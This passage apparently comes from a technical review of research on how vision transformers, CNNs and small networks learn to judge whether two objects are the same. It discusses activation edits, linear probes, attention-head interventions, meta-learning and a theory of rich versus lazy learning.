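b₁′ = Rᵀ(m ⊙ z₁ + (1 − m) ⊙ Rb₁)

b₂′ = Rᵀ(m ⊙ z₂ + (1 − m) ⊙ Rb₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the new vectors, equal in the first test and unequal in the second. Everything outside the mask stays as it was.

The researchers made the new vectors in four ways, three of which start from codes they had saved from a separate set of images.

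| Source | How the researchers made each vector | Success in changing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sums | Add the saved codes of two randomly chosen objects | Best |
| Averages | Average the saved codes of two randomly chosen objects | Weaker |
| Samples | Draw each number separately from a normal distribution fitted to that number's saved values | Limited |
| Random noise | Draw each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | None |

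The edits worked best at layers 2 and 3. By then the network has built usable codes for the objects but has not yet done most of the comparing. Results were broadly similar for the CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches, DINOv2, and most of the other networks tested.

The success with sums rules out memorising a list of exact codes, because the sum of two colour codes is not normally the code of any training colour. A network could still memorise more loosely, by treating each new code as the nearest familiar colour and then checking its list. Two identical codes would always be treated as the same colour, while two unequal ones usually would not.

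Lepori and colleagues do not explain why sums worked better than averages, but distance may be part of the reason. For any four codes a, b, c and d, the sums a + b and c + d are twice as far apart as the corresponding averages. If the network measures similarity and answers "same" above a threshold, it will mistake two unequal averages for a match more often than two unequal sums. Separate scores for the equal and unequal vectors would test this, because the mistakes should occur only with the unequal ones.

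Sampling each number in a code separately, or using random noise, also loses the relationships between the numbers. Suppose real colour codes have two numbers that are always equal, such as (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). The sum of the first two codes is (4, 4) and their average is (2, 2), so both keep the pattern. Drawing the two numbers separately can give (1, 5), which doesn't resemble any colour's code. Random noise doesn't keep the usual size of the numbers either, so it may disrupt the later layers in ways that have little to do with the comparison. Still, the failure with noise shows that the operation is not the ideal one, which would work on arbitrary vectors.

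The four sources also differed in how they filled an object's tokens. In ViT-B/16, where an object covers four tokens, sums and averages gave each token its own vector, while samples and noise put the same vector into all four. This might have made samples and noise look worse than they are. But the results were much the same in the transformer with 32-pixel patches, where each object has only one token and this difference disappears.

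### Reversing one pair's judgement

The replacement experiment changes the inputs to the comparison, and a second experiment changes its output. The second experiment uses relational match-to-sample (RMTS), a task in which the network must judge two pairs of objects and then compare the judgements.

Lepori and colleagues first trained a linear probe at each layer to read whether a pair was "same" or "different" from the pair's tokens. Leaving out any constants, the probe calculates two scores from the internal state h and chooses the larger:

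score for "same" = d_same · h

score for "different" = d_diff · h

The vectors d_same and d_diff are directions in the residual stream. To turn a "different" pair into a "same" pair, the researchers added the first direction to the pair's tokens:

h′ = h + d_same

To make the opposite change, they added d_diff instead. They used the probe's weights as they were, without adjusting their size.

With invented numbers, let d_same be (1, −1), d_diff be (−1, 1) and h be (0.2, 1). The scores are −0.8 for "same" and 0.8 for "different". Adding d_same to h gives (1.2, 0), and the scores become 1.2 and −1.2. The probe's reading changes from "different" to "same" simply because adding a direction always raises the score for that direction, so the meaningful test is whether the network's final answer changes.

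In one example image, the display pair is two red circles and the sample pair is a green star and a yellow triangle. The first pair is "same" and the second is "different", so the correct final answer is "different". The researchers add the direction d_same to the tokens of the star and the triangle and run the remaining layers. If those layers use this direction as the judgement of whether a pair's objects are the same, they now compare "same" with "same", and the final answer should become "same" even though the image has not changed.

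The table gives the expected result for each kind of image when the edit applies to the sample pair.

| Display pair | Sample pair | Answer before | Direction added | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | d_diff | Different |
| Same | Different | Different | d_same | Same |
| Different | Same | Different | d_diff | Same |
| Different | Different | Same | d_same | Different |

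Adding d_diff should make the final answer "different" when the display pair is "same", and "same" when the display pair is "different". A vector that always pushed the network towards one answer would therefore succeed in only about half the cases. Reliable success means that later layers combine the edited judgement with the judgement about the other pair.

In the CLIP transformer, the edit worked reliably at layer 5, where attention between the two objects of a pair also peaks. As a control, the researchers added the direction a pair already had, such as d_same to a "same" pair. This did not reverse the answer at any layer, so adding a vector of roughly that size is not enough by itself. Random vectors of the same length would have been a stricter control, because they would not push the pair further towards the judgement it already had.

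The edit also worked in the CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches and worked extremely well in DINOv2. Lepori and colleagues conclude that these networks represent "same" and "different" in a form that doesn't depend on how the objects look. Their evidence covers only pairs drawn from the 256 objects used in training, so it doesn't establish whether one direction would also work for squiggles or photographs.

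### Networks without a shared direction

The edit worked much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE transformers. Halving or doubling the added vector helped little in the DINO and ImageNet models.

Lepori and colleagues infer that these networks have no single representation of "same", or of "different", that holds for all objects. A network might, for example, record a match between red objects along one direction and a match between blue objects along another. A probe could still find a direction between the two that separates many of the "same" pairs from the "different" ones, but adding that direction would not reliably reproduce either kind of match.

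MAE nevertheless did well on RMTS, so a network can do the task without a direction that this method can find. When the researchers replaced colour and shape codes, the same three networks gave results broadly like CLIP's. They could compare some unfamiliar codes, but apparently did not store the result in the same way for every pair.

### Judgements that remain readable after use

In the CLIP transformer, the probe's accuracy reached its maximum around layer 5 and stayed high through the last layer, while the edit's success fell steeply after layer 5. So the judgement about each pair can still be read from the later layers, but editing it there no longer changes the answer.

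The structure of a transformer makes this likely. An attention head copies information from one token to another and leaves the original where it was. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so old information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose a head in layer 6 copies the sample pair's judgement to the tokens where the network will combine the two judgements. A probe at layer 9 can still read the judgement from the sample pair's tokens, but editing those tokens at layer 9 is too late because the network is already using the copy.

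Two other explanations are possible. The residual stream may be larger in deeper layers, so the unadjusted vector is too small to have an effect. Or a probe on a deep layer may find a direction that correlates with the judgement but is never used by the network. Editing the tokens that receive the copy, at the layer where they receive it, would help distinguish these explanations from copying. If copying is the right explanation, that edit should reverse the answer.

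*From Perception to Integration* (2026) found similar gaps in vision-language models. It tested four kinds of visual judgement by replacing a model's internal states with those from an image that had a different correct answer. In some late layers, a linear classifier could still read the right answer from these states, but replacing them no longer had a consistent advantage over a control.

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied the gap between the information in a model's internal state and its answers. The task was like that of Shahgir and colleagues, in which the model has to find the exact copy of a marked shape in another image. When the shapes were squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 41 per cent of the time. A probe on the internal state from which the model produces its answer scored 64 per cent, so that state contained information the model did not use.

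Zhang then removed the part of the state that the probe relied on, or made it two or four times larger. Neither edit changed accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Adding a strong push towards a particular answer letter did change about 3 per cent of answers, while adding random vectors changed at most 0.4 per cent. At layer 5, the CLIP transformer uses the judgement that a probe can read, but it stops using it in later layers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the answer that the probe reads seems to play no part in producing the output.

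Zhang also found nearly the same gap between probe and answer for familiar shapes as for squiggles, which complicates the claim by Shahgir and colleagues that such models do badly on squiggles because squiggles have no names. Comparing internal states at the marked locations gives very high scores, but these may overstate what the model has worked out. The correct shapes in Zhang's images are exact copies, and the same kind of comparison was already close to perfect on the image encoder's output, before the language model had processed anything.

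### Directions for other relations

Researchers have also looked for vectors that represent spatial relations and actions. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) looked for them in OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, two models that take images and text. They showed a model four images, each with the names of two objects in it. The two objects were related in the same way in every image, such as one above the other. They then showed the model a fifth image, named one object in it, and asked for the object related to it in that way.

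The researchers recorded each attention head's average output for one relation. They inserted that output into prompts whose examples mixed several relations, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. Only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had much effect. Adding up the average outputs of the ten most effective heads gives what they call a function vector, v. They then gave the model a single image with no examples and added the vector to its internal state:

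h′ = h + v

This has the same form as the RMTS edit, but the vector in RMTS, d_same, represents the result of comparing two objects, while a function vector for "above" specifies which relation to look for.

On images of ten objects absent from the earlier stages, Qwen3-VL scored 21.3 per cent when it learned from examples in the prompt and 23.3 per cent with the function vector. After the researchers trained the vector on 1,000 further examples, with the model's weights fixed, accuracy rose to 72.2 per cent. This result is good evidence that adding a single vector can make the model apply a relation to new objects, but it is weaker evidence that the model already contained such a vector, because most of the improvement came from training the vector.

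Fu and colleagues also combined vectors to represent relations such as "above left". They weighted each vector in proportion to the probability it gave the correct object in one example. If the "above" vector gave that object a probability of 0.3, the "left" vector 0.2 and the others zero, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. The combined vectors raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy to 45.1 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent with four examples in the prompt.

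"Same" differs from spatial relations such as "left of" in two ways that could affect how a network represents it. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) calculated vectors for relations such as "left" and "behind" by subtracting one object's representation from another's. These vectors lost their regular arrangement when the researchers removed the codes for image position, but a vector for "same" should work wherever the objects are. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) found a separate direction in the network's representations that marks which object is the target and which is the reference. A network needs that distinction for "left of" but not for "same", which holds in either order.

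### Which components compare the objects

Lepori and colleagues locate the comparison in a range of layers but don't identify which attention heads and feed-forward layers carry it out. (A feed-forward layer is a small network that the transformer applies to each token separately after attention.) The continuity-sensitive heads that Tartaglini and Lepori identified in 2026 help to form objects, so finding them doesn't show which components compare objects.

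The attention weights might encode whether two objects are the same. A head that matched tokens by appearance would make one object's tokens attend more to the other's when the objects were alike, which would change the head's output. Alternatively, attention might only copy one object's codes to the other's tokens, and the feed-forward layers could then compare them using pairs of units that calculate a − b and b − a, much as a CNN can compare two pixels.

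An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by applying the attention weights from a "different" image to a "same" image with the same layout. If the result depends on the weights, the network should output "different". If it depends on the copied codes, the output should stay "same".

In either case, the network has to represent two identical objects as separate while detecting that they are alike. *Objects as Addresses* suggests how attention could do both. In heads that distinguish individual objects, the queries and keys best indicated which object a patch belonged to. The values, which hold the content a head copies, better preserved the object's category. However, the study did not test same-different judgement.

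The most detailed evidence about comparison comes from vision-language models that receive two images. Zhang used models whose image encoder processes each image separately, so any comparison must happen in the language model. There, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the second image's tokens must get information from the first image's tokens. Zhang selected the attention heads that best linked each shape to its counterpart, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

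To test whether the models needed these heads, Zhang kept the total attention from the second image to the first the same but either spread it evenly over the first image or shuffled it. The tasks were matching copied shapes, matching points in two views of one scene, and matching parts of different objects in the same category. Chance accuracy was 25 per cent. The table gives accuracy before the change and the drop after it, in percentage points. The last column gives the largest drop from similar changes to any of 13 other sets of heads.

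| Model and task | Accuracy before | Drop, spread evenly | Drop, shuffled | Largest drop, other heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, copied shapes | 41.2 | 17.2 | 18.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, two views | 76.2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, object parts | 46.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, copied shapes | 48.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, two views | 53.6 | 16.8 | 14.6 | 4.2 |
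| InternVL3.5-8B, object parts | 34.8 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Redirecting the attention of these heads reduced Qwen3-VL-8B to chance on copied shapes. It still scored about 44 per cent on two views of a scene, so other heads or layers must contribute to that task. The heads had little effect on matching object parts, where both models were already weak.

Zhang also blocked the attention altogether, but the result was misleading. Blocking lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on copied shapes by 17.4 points, but in about half the cases it also pushed the size of the internal state outside its usual range. In the remaining cases, accuracy dropped by only 3.1 points. Redistributing the attention rarely had this side effect, and excluding the affected cases left its accuracy drops about the same. A similar check on the random vectors in Lepori and colleagues' replacement experiment would show whether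 those vectors failed because they disrupted the network.

These heads seem to compute a degree of similarity. In Qwen3-VL-8B, when the shapes were exact copies, attention to the marked location was about 10 times as strong from the correct option as from the wrong options. The ratio fell to 1.9 for two views of a scene and 1.3 for parts of different objects. The marker itself also attracted attention from the wrong options, so appearance was not the only influence. When Zhang drew similar markers at the locations that matched the wrong options, much of those options' attention moved there.

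Training these heads gives weaker evidence that they are special. Training only their queries and keys raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on object parts from 43.0 to 71.2 per cent. Doing the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing these heads.

*Matching Object or Relation?* looks for attention heads that represent relations between several objects. Its patterns, such as small-large-small, depend on sameness because the first and third objects must match and the second must differ. The researchers compared the model's internal states at each layer for four images: the examples, one image that reused their objects, and one that repeated their pattern. In early layers, the examples were closest to the image with the same objects. In late layers, they moved closer to the image with the same pattern,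 and this change came earlier and more sharply in larger models.

In each model, the researchers found one attention head that pushed the model toward the relational choice much more strongly than the other heads did, and another that did the same for the object choice. Replacing such a head's output shifted the difference between the two answers' scores by about one unit, which multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by about 2.7. Disabling the relational heads also hurt performance more than disabling random heads did on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. But when a model reasoned step by step, it reached the relational answer without depending on those heads.

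The study calls these groups of heads and layers "circuits", but it does not trace all the connections between them or establish how a head determines that two objects match. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes an earlier step that such a comparison may need. In the vision-language models it examined, some heads compute a position code for the next object to be described. Other heads use that code to retrieve the object's features, attending mainly to the object's patches.

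In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) present a method for tracing the connections in a vision transformer. They treat each attention head and feed-forward layer as a point in a graph, with lines showing which outputs reach which later components. They run the network on an ordinary image and on a version with the relevant object painted out. They then replace the value each connection carries with its value from the altered image, one connection at a time, and discard the connection if this makes little difference. The remaining connections form the circuit.

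Żukowska and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet transformer and a CLIP transformer, two kinds of network that responded differently to the RMTS edit. They studied object recognition and resistance to misleading text in images, neither of which requires comparing two objects. For the same-different task, the altered image could differ from the original only in the colour of one object. The important connections would then include those that carry the colour to the comparison and those that carry the result to the answer.

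## Training conditions under which a general comparison is learned

In the 2024 experiments, adding a "same" or "different" direction reliably changed the answers of the CLIP and DINOv2 transformers, but worked much less well in the DINO, ImageNet and MAE transformers. CLIP and DINOv2 were also pretrained on far more images (400 million and 142 million) than the ImageNet network (14.2 million) or DINO and MAE (1.28 million each). Lepori and colleagues suggest that the amount of pretraining data, rather than the pretraining method, may let a transformer form objects first and then compare them.

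### The number of pretraining images

The table gives accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. "Seen" accuracy is measured on other images of those 32 combinations, and "new" accuracy is measured on combinations absent from fine-tuning.

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Same-different, seen | Same-different, new | RMTS, seen | RMTS, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
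| CLIP | 400 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 94.7 |
| ImageNet | 14.2 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 1.28 | 92.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 1.28 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| None | 0 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The pretrained networks performed similarly on the same-different task but differed clearly on RMTS, where CLIP and DINOv2 scored about 10 points higher than the rest on new combinations. Among the other networks, pretraining on more images did not consistently help. DINO and MAE were pretrained on an eleventh as many images as the ImageNet network, yet DINO did slightly better than it on RMTS, and MAE did slightly better on both tasks when all 256 combinations appeared in training.

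The case for scale rests on two networks that also differ from the others in other ways. The closest to a controlled comparison is DINO against DINOv2, since both train on images alone, but DINOv2 uses a revised method and smaller patches. A proper test would pretrain one design by one method on 1, 10 and 100 million images. Lepori and colleagues leave that to future work, but they cite a 2021 study by Raghu and colleagues, which found that vision transformers pretrained on more data tend to attend locally in early layers and globally in later ones.

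DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images but scored only 48.0 per cent on the photorealistic rendered objects, while CLIP scored 93.9 per cent, so a large training set was not enough. CLIP might have done better because it was trained with captions or because its dataset was even larger.

DINOv2's score could also be explained by a threshold too strict to count two views of one object as the same. Lepori and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, not the AUC, which would show whether DINOv2 had separated the two classes at all.

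Even CLIP's comparison does not always transfer fully to new shapes and colours. After fine-tuning on the 32 combinations, the CLIP transformer with 32-pixel patches scored 98.0 per cent on the same-different task when both the shapes and the colours were new. On RMTS, its score fell from 98.3 per cent on new combinations to 86.2 per cent on new shapes and colours.

### Separable codes and generalisation

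Lepori and colleagues also examined whether networks that store shape and colour separately generalise better. For each network trained on the 32 combinations, they averaged the best success rates of its DAS swaps for shape and for colour. Networks with higher averages did better on seen combinations, new combinations, and new shapes and colours.

This is weak evidence that separable codes cause generalisation. The comparison includes six networks on the same-different task and five on RMTS, where the researchers left out the network trained from scratch because it performed at chance. CLIP and DINOv2 had the most separable codes in the main experiments and also the most pretraining data, so the amount of pretraining data could explain both their separability and their accuracy.

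The two measurements also overlap. A swap succeeds only if the network gives the right answer for the edited pair, so a network that often misjudges pairs will get a low swap score regardless of how it stores colour. Some of the images the researchers used to find the codes also showed combinations absent from the network's training, which they concede makes the link with new combinations less surprising.

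Locatello and colleagues had earlier found no such link in variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. Lepori and colleagues reply that many of those networks lacked separable codes.

### Adding the two stages by force

Changing the training is a stronger test. Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on the 32 combinations, adding one or both of two terms to the loss.

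The disentanglement loss acts on layer 3. One probe predicts an object's shape from half of each token's 768 numbers, and another predicts its colour from the other half. The probes' errors feed back into the transformer, which pushes it to store shape and colour in separate places.

The pipeline loss acts on attention. It rewards attention within objects in layers 3 to 5 and attention between the two objects of a pair in layers 6 and 7. For RMTS, it also rewards attention between pairs in layers 8 and 9. In each of these layers, the researchers chose four, six or eight heads at random before training and kept the same ones throughout. The loss is

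pipeline loss = average over layers of (1 − average score of the chosen heads)

where a score of 1 means that all of a head's attention follows the desired pattern. If four heads in layer 6 score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, that layer contributes 0.5. The loss leaves the details open. A token could satisfy the within-object part by attending only to itself.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Added loss | Training images | Test images, seen combinations | New combinations |
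|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | None | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Same-different | Disentanglement | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Same-different | Pipeline | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| RMTS | None | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| RMTS | Both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Either loss alone is enough for the same-different task, but RMTS needs both. With only the pipeline loss, the RMTS network's accuracy rose to 66 per cent on the training images but stayed at chance on the test images, so it seems to have memorised some of the training images.

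In a further set of runs on RMTS, the disentanglement loss and the within-pair part of the pipeline loss were enough by themselves to reach 85.6 per cent accuracy. No version exceeded 51 per cent without the within-pair part, or 61.3 per cent without the disentanglement loss. The rewards for attention within objects and between pairs each added only a few points.

In these runs, the version with every loss scored 91.4 per cent on the test images, compared with 94.1 in the main results. Both sets of results give 77.4 on new combinations. The version with only the disentanglement loss scored 49.4 instead of 54.4. The paper doesn't explain these differences, but they could easily come from separate training runs, and neither changes the conclusion.

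On new combinations in the same-different task, networks trained with the disentanglement loss scored 86.1 per cent, compared with 92.3 per cent for the pipeline loss. This is unexpected, because separate codes should help most with new combinations. The training set may explain the result. Each shape appeared in only two colours, so recognising a colour narrows down the possible shapes, and a network could satisfy both probes without storing shape and colour independently.

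These losses also give the network information that the CLIP transformer did not receive in fine-tuning. The disentanglement loss requires the shape and colour of every object, and the pipeline loss requires labels showing which patches belong to which object. Some of the improvement may come from these extra labels rather than from separate codes. A control could train both probes on the same 768 numbers, which would supply the labels without encouraging separate codes. Neither loss specifies how to compare two objects, though, so the network still had to learn that from "same" and "different" labels.

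The network without added losses may also be a weak baseline. It didn't even fit its training images, unlike the 2023 networks that memorised squiggles. Lepori and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth for every network, which suits weights that need only small adjustments but may be too low for random ones. Tartaglini and colleagues tried rates up to 100 times higher, and their transformer trained from scratch reached 93 per cent on new coloured shapes, although mostly by comparing colour.

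### Runs that miss the general solution

Good pretraining and good training images don't guarantee that a network learns a general comparison. Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the CLIP transformer on squiggles five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Four runs transferred almost perfectly to the other kinds of object, but one did much worse. When they trained CLIP ResNet-50 on handwritten characters, two of five runs did poorly. No other combination of network and training set showed this split between good and bad runs.

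All five transformer runs began from the same CLIP weights, so the pretrained features alone can't have decided the outcome. A seed usually controls things like the order of the training images and the starting weights of the new classifier. These small differences apparently led one run to a different solution.

The training does not favour the general solution over a narrower one that also labels squiggles correctly. The researchers chose their settings by accuracy on new squiggles, which can't distinguish the two solutions. Five runs are too few to estimate how often training fails to produce the general one. One failure in five is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent.

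In their 2024 results, Lepori and colleagues give one score per network without a range across runs, so differences of a few points between the networks could reflect the random seed as much as the pretraining.

### Training for what carries over

In 2025, Gupta and colleagues changed the training procedure. They used the small CNN designs that Kim and colleagues had tested, with two, four or six convolutional layers and no pretraining. The images came from the original squiggle family and the nine families that Puebla and Bowers had added.

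Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ with a low total loss over all the families:

ordinary loss = Σₜ Lₜ(φ)

Gupta and colleagues used a meta-learning method called MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which measures the loss after a short practice step:

MAML loss = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here θ is the shared set of starting weights, ∇Lₜ(θ) is the gradient of the loss for family t, and α is the size of the practice step. Training proceeds in episodes, each with images from one family:

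1. Copy the network and adjust the copy's weights using 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images, called the support set.
2. Test the adjusted copy on three other images, called the query set.
3. Change the original weights θ so that the same practice would have led to fewer errors on the query set.

Suppose an image in the support set shows two matching polygons, each with a sharp corner at the top. Learning that sharp corners mean "same" would reduce the error on that image but rarely help with the query images, which show other polygons. Learning to check whether the corners match would help with both. The third step therefore rewards changes that carry over from one set of shapes to another, whereas ordinary training rewards any change that reduces the error on the images it is training on.

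Each family had 1,000 episodes, or roughly 100,000 images in all. The ordinary networks used the pooled images from these episodes, so both methods used identical data.

With ordinary training, all three designs averaged about 50 per cent on new images from the ten families. But the two-layer network scored 99 per cent on Scrambled and 80 per cent on Lines. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these two families are easier for shallow networks because they contain only straight lines and right angles.

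With meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on every family, and its scores were consistent across ten seeds. The two-layer network remained at chance on most families, so the training method helped only when the network was deep enough.

Gupta and colleagues then left each family out of training in turn and tested the six-layer CNN on the omitted family. Accuracy was about 95 per cent or higher on seven of the ten families. The exceptions were Arrows, Lines and Scrambled, which had also been among the hardest for the much larger pretrained ResNets of Puebla and Bowers. The CNN was above chance even on Lines, its worst family.

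The comparison with those ResNets may not be quite fair. The network practises on a support set in every episode, so when it was tested on a left-out family, it apparently had up to ten labelled images from that family, while the ResNets had none. Many earlier failures on new families came partly from a badly placed threshold, and a few labelled examples might be enough to move it. Testing the network without the practice step would show how much of the same-different comparison was already in θ.

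The two training methods also used different learning rates. Ordinary training used 0.001, while meta-learning used 0.01 for the practice step and 0.0001 for the shared weights. Testing more settings for the ordinary networks would make the contrast more convincing. Still, the jump from chance to almost perfect accuracy on the same images is large, and it shows that a six-layer CNN can represent a comparison that works across all ten families.

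### Rich and lazy learning

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, a 2025 paper by Tong and Pehlevan, offers a mathematical account of when a network learns to compare. It studies a multi-layer perceptron with one hidden layer, whose two objects are random vectors z₁ and z₂ of length d. Joined end to end, they form the input x, and the network calculates

f(x) = (1 / (γ√d)) Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

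It answers "same" when f is positive. Each hidden unit i has input weights wᵢ and an output weight aᵢ.

The parameter γ controls how rich learning is. The learning rate is proportional to γ², so each training step moves the weights by an amount proportional to γ but changes the output by about the same amount for any γ. Learning is rich when γ is 1 and lazy when γ is close to zero, meaning that the hidden units barely change.

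Tong and Pehlevan first built a solution by hand from four hidden units. Let s₁ be the sum of the numbers in z₁, and s₂ the sum of those in z₂. Their network computes

f = |s₁ + s₂| − ρ|s₁ − s₂|

where ρ is the strength of the negative output weights relative to the positive ones. If the objects are the same, the second term vanishes and f is 2|s₁|, which is positive. If they are different, f is negative with probability (2/π) arctan ρ. That probability is 50 per cent when ρ is 1, 94 per cent when ρ is 10, and close to 100 per cent when ρ is very large.

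Rearranging the formula shows that the network answers "same" whenever |s₁ − s₂| is less than |s₁ + s₂|/ρ. When ρ is 10, it labels sums of 1 and 0.5 "different" but sums of 1 and 0.9 "same". So even this solution, which Tong and Pehlevan treat as a model of conceptual behaviour, tolerates small differences. Random vectors are rarely that close, so the tolerance causes few errors on this task.

Does training find such a solution? Split a unit's input weights into u for the left object and v for the right one. If the unit squares its input instead of using max(0, ·), a short calculation shows that its average output is higher for "same" pairs than for "different" pairs by

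2(u · v) / d

For weights of fixed total length, this difference is largest when u = v and most negative when u = −v. Units that push the output toward "same" should therefore add the two objects, and units that push it toward "different" should subtract them. Tong and Pehlevan prove this for the solution that best separates the two classes on average, given unlimited data and fixed output weights. In simulations with the original network, rich training produced this arrangement but lazy training did not.

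For the original network, they derived an approximate accuracy on new vectors after rich training on L different vectors, with L at least 3:

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The formula gives about 91 per cent for three training vectors, 97 per cent for five, and almost 100 per cent for ten. It does not depend on the length d, so longer vectors should be no harder. The derivation relies on several rough approximations, but the simulations match the formula closely.

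For lazy training, they proved that the error on new vectors is at most of the order of

exp(−L / d²)

To keep the error low, the number of vectors, L, may have to grow with the square of their dimension, d. Doubling d may then require four times as many vectors. This is an upper bound, so a lazy network could need fewer, but in the simulations the number needed grew at about the predicted rate.

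Given enough training vectors, a lazy network also does well on new ones, so it is not simply memorising. It can use statistical differences between the classes. For example, the sum of all the numbers in x varies more across "same" pairs than across "different" pairs. When Tong and Pehlevan added random noise to each object, the rich networks approached the best accuracy possible for new objects. The lazier ones levelled off at a lower accuracy, but at high noise they still beat an ideal model that assumed every object came from the training set.

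The theory assumes that the two objects are already separated and in fixed positions, which removes much of what makes images difficult, so Tong and Pehlevan also tested images. Besides the PSVRT patterns, they used pentominoes, which are shapes made of five joined squares. Two pentominoes counted as "same" even if one was rotated. Richer networks again needed fewer training shapes, though their accuracy fell somewhat as the images grew. These networks also learned without the special training schedule that Gülçehre and Bengio had needed for a similar network.

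Object placement was much simpler in these tests than in earlier CNN experiments because every object occupied one cell of a grid. A three-by-three grid has only 36 pairs of positions, so a network could learn a separate comparison for each pair. The results don't show that rich learning would work with the thousands of relative placements on which the CNNs of 2018 failed.

In a harder task, networks judged whether two photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection belonged to the same class, and were tested on classes absent from training. Richer networks generally did better with fewer training classes, but the richest did worst, possibly because it fitted individual photographs too closely.

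Neither Lepori and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues varied richness directly, so its role in their results is unknown. Learning rate and starting weights both affect richness, and a very low learning rate like the one in the 2024 experiments could limit how far a transformer's features move from their random starting point. Varying richness in those transformers would show whether they failed because their features moved too little or because they needed the information about objects that the added losses supplied.

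## Does the evidence show an abstract relation?

The CLIP transformer's success on same-different images has three possible explanations. It may compute an abstract relation, using one operation that works on the representations of any two objects. It may measure graded similarity and answer "same" above a threshold. Or it may rely on a shortcut that no test has exposed.

### What each explanation accounts for

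The simplest explanation for how widely the judgement transfers is that the models learned an abstract relation. After Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on black squiggles, it judged handwritten characters and photographs almost perfectly. In the transformer that Lepori and colleagues studied, the comparison worked on some colour and shape codes that no training object had produced. Adding a fixed direction also reversed that transformer's judgement about a pair. But the comparison failed on random vectors, and a fully abstract operation should work on those too.

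Graded similarity explains the errors better than an abstract relation does. If a network judges by graded similarity, its errors should mostly be "same" answers to different objects that look alike, and this was true of the transformer trained on squiggles. The results on the Lines family are harder to explain this way, because the transformer tended to score mirrored figures as more alike than exact copies, which no reasonable measure of similarity should do.

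The main reason to suspect that the squiggle-trained transformer uses a shortcut is that another transformer, fine-tuned on random noise, did well on photographs even though it probably compared only a small region of each object. A similar shortcut is unlikely to explain the squiggle-trained transformer's results, since it would have to work for photographs, coloured outlines, filled polygons and rendered objects seen from different sides.

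However, the broadest transfer results come from a transformer fine-tuned on squiggles, while the edits to internal states come from a different one, fine-tuned on 256 coloured shapes. The second network also did well on the rendered objects, but the edits to its states can't rule out a shortcut in the first.

### A comparison can be both abstract and graded

Suppose a network represents two objects as vectors u and v and answers "same" whenever

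|u − v| < ε

This rule is abstract because it works for any two vectors, but it also measures graded similarity because it depends on how far apart they are. Setting ε close to zero would make the comparison nearly exact, but the rule would then fail on the images of Lepori and colleagues, where two red squares never have the same pixels and will rarely have exactly the same representation.

The two explanations differ more over what happens to the result. A network could turn it into a category, "same" or "different", or keep the degree of similarity. *Darwin's Mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that an animal could pass relational match-to-sample (RMTS) by comparing how varied the two displays look, without any concept of sameness. If so, RMTS may not require a category, even though the network must compare its judgements about two pairs.

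A transformer could try something like this by calculating how similar the two objects in each pair are and answering "same" when the two similarities are close. Suppose the similarity is 1.0 for identical objects, 0.6 for objects that differ only in colour, and 0.1 for objects that differ in both colour and shape.

| Display pair | Sample pair | Gap between similarities | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
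| Colour and shape differ (0.1) | Only colour differs (0.6) | 0.5 | Same |
| Identical (1.0) | Only colour differs (0.6) | 0.4 | Different |

The image labelled "same" has the larger gap, so no threshold on the gap classifies both images correctly. These cases are fairly rare. Each of the 256 objects differs from 225 others in both properties and from 30 in only one, so about 12 per cent of randomly chosen "different" pairs would differ in only one. If objects that differ only in shape also have a similarity of 0.6, the best threshold would be about 95 per cent accurate.

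The CLIP and DINOv2 transformers scored about 98 per cent on RMTS, which is higher than this version of the rule can explain. The MAE, ImageNet and DINO transformers scored between 88 and 93 per cent, so they could be using it. They are also the networks in which adding a "same" or "different" direction worked poorly.

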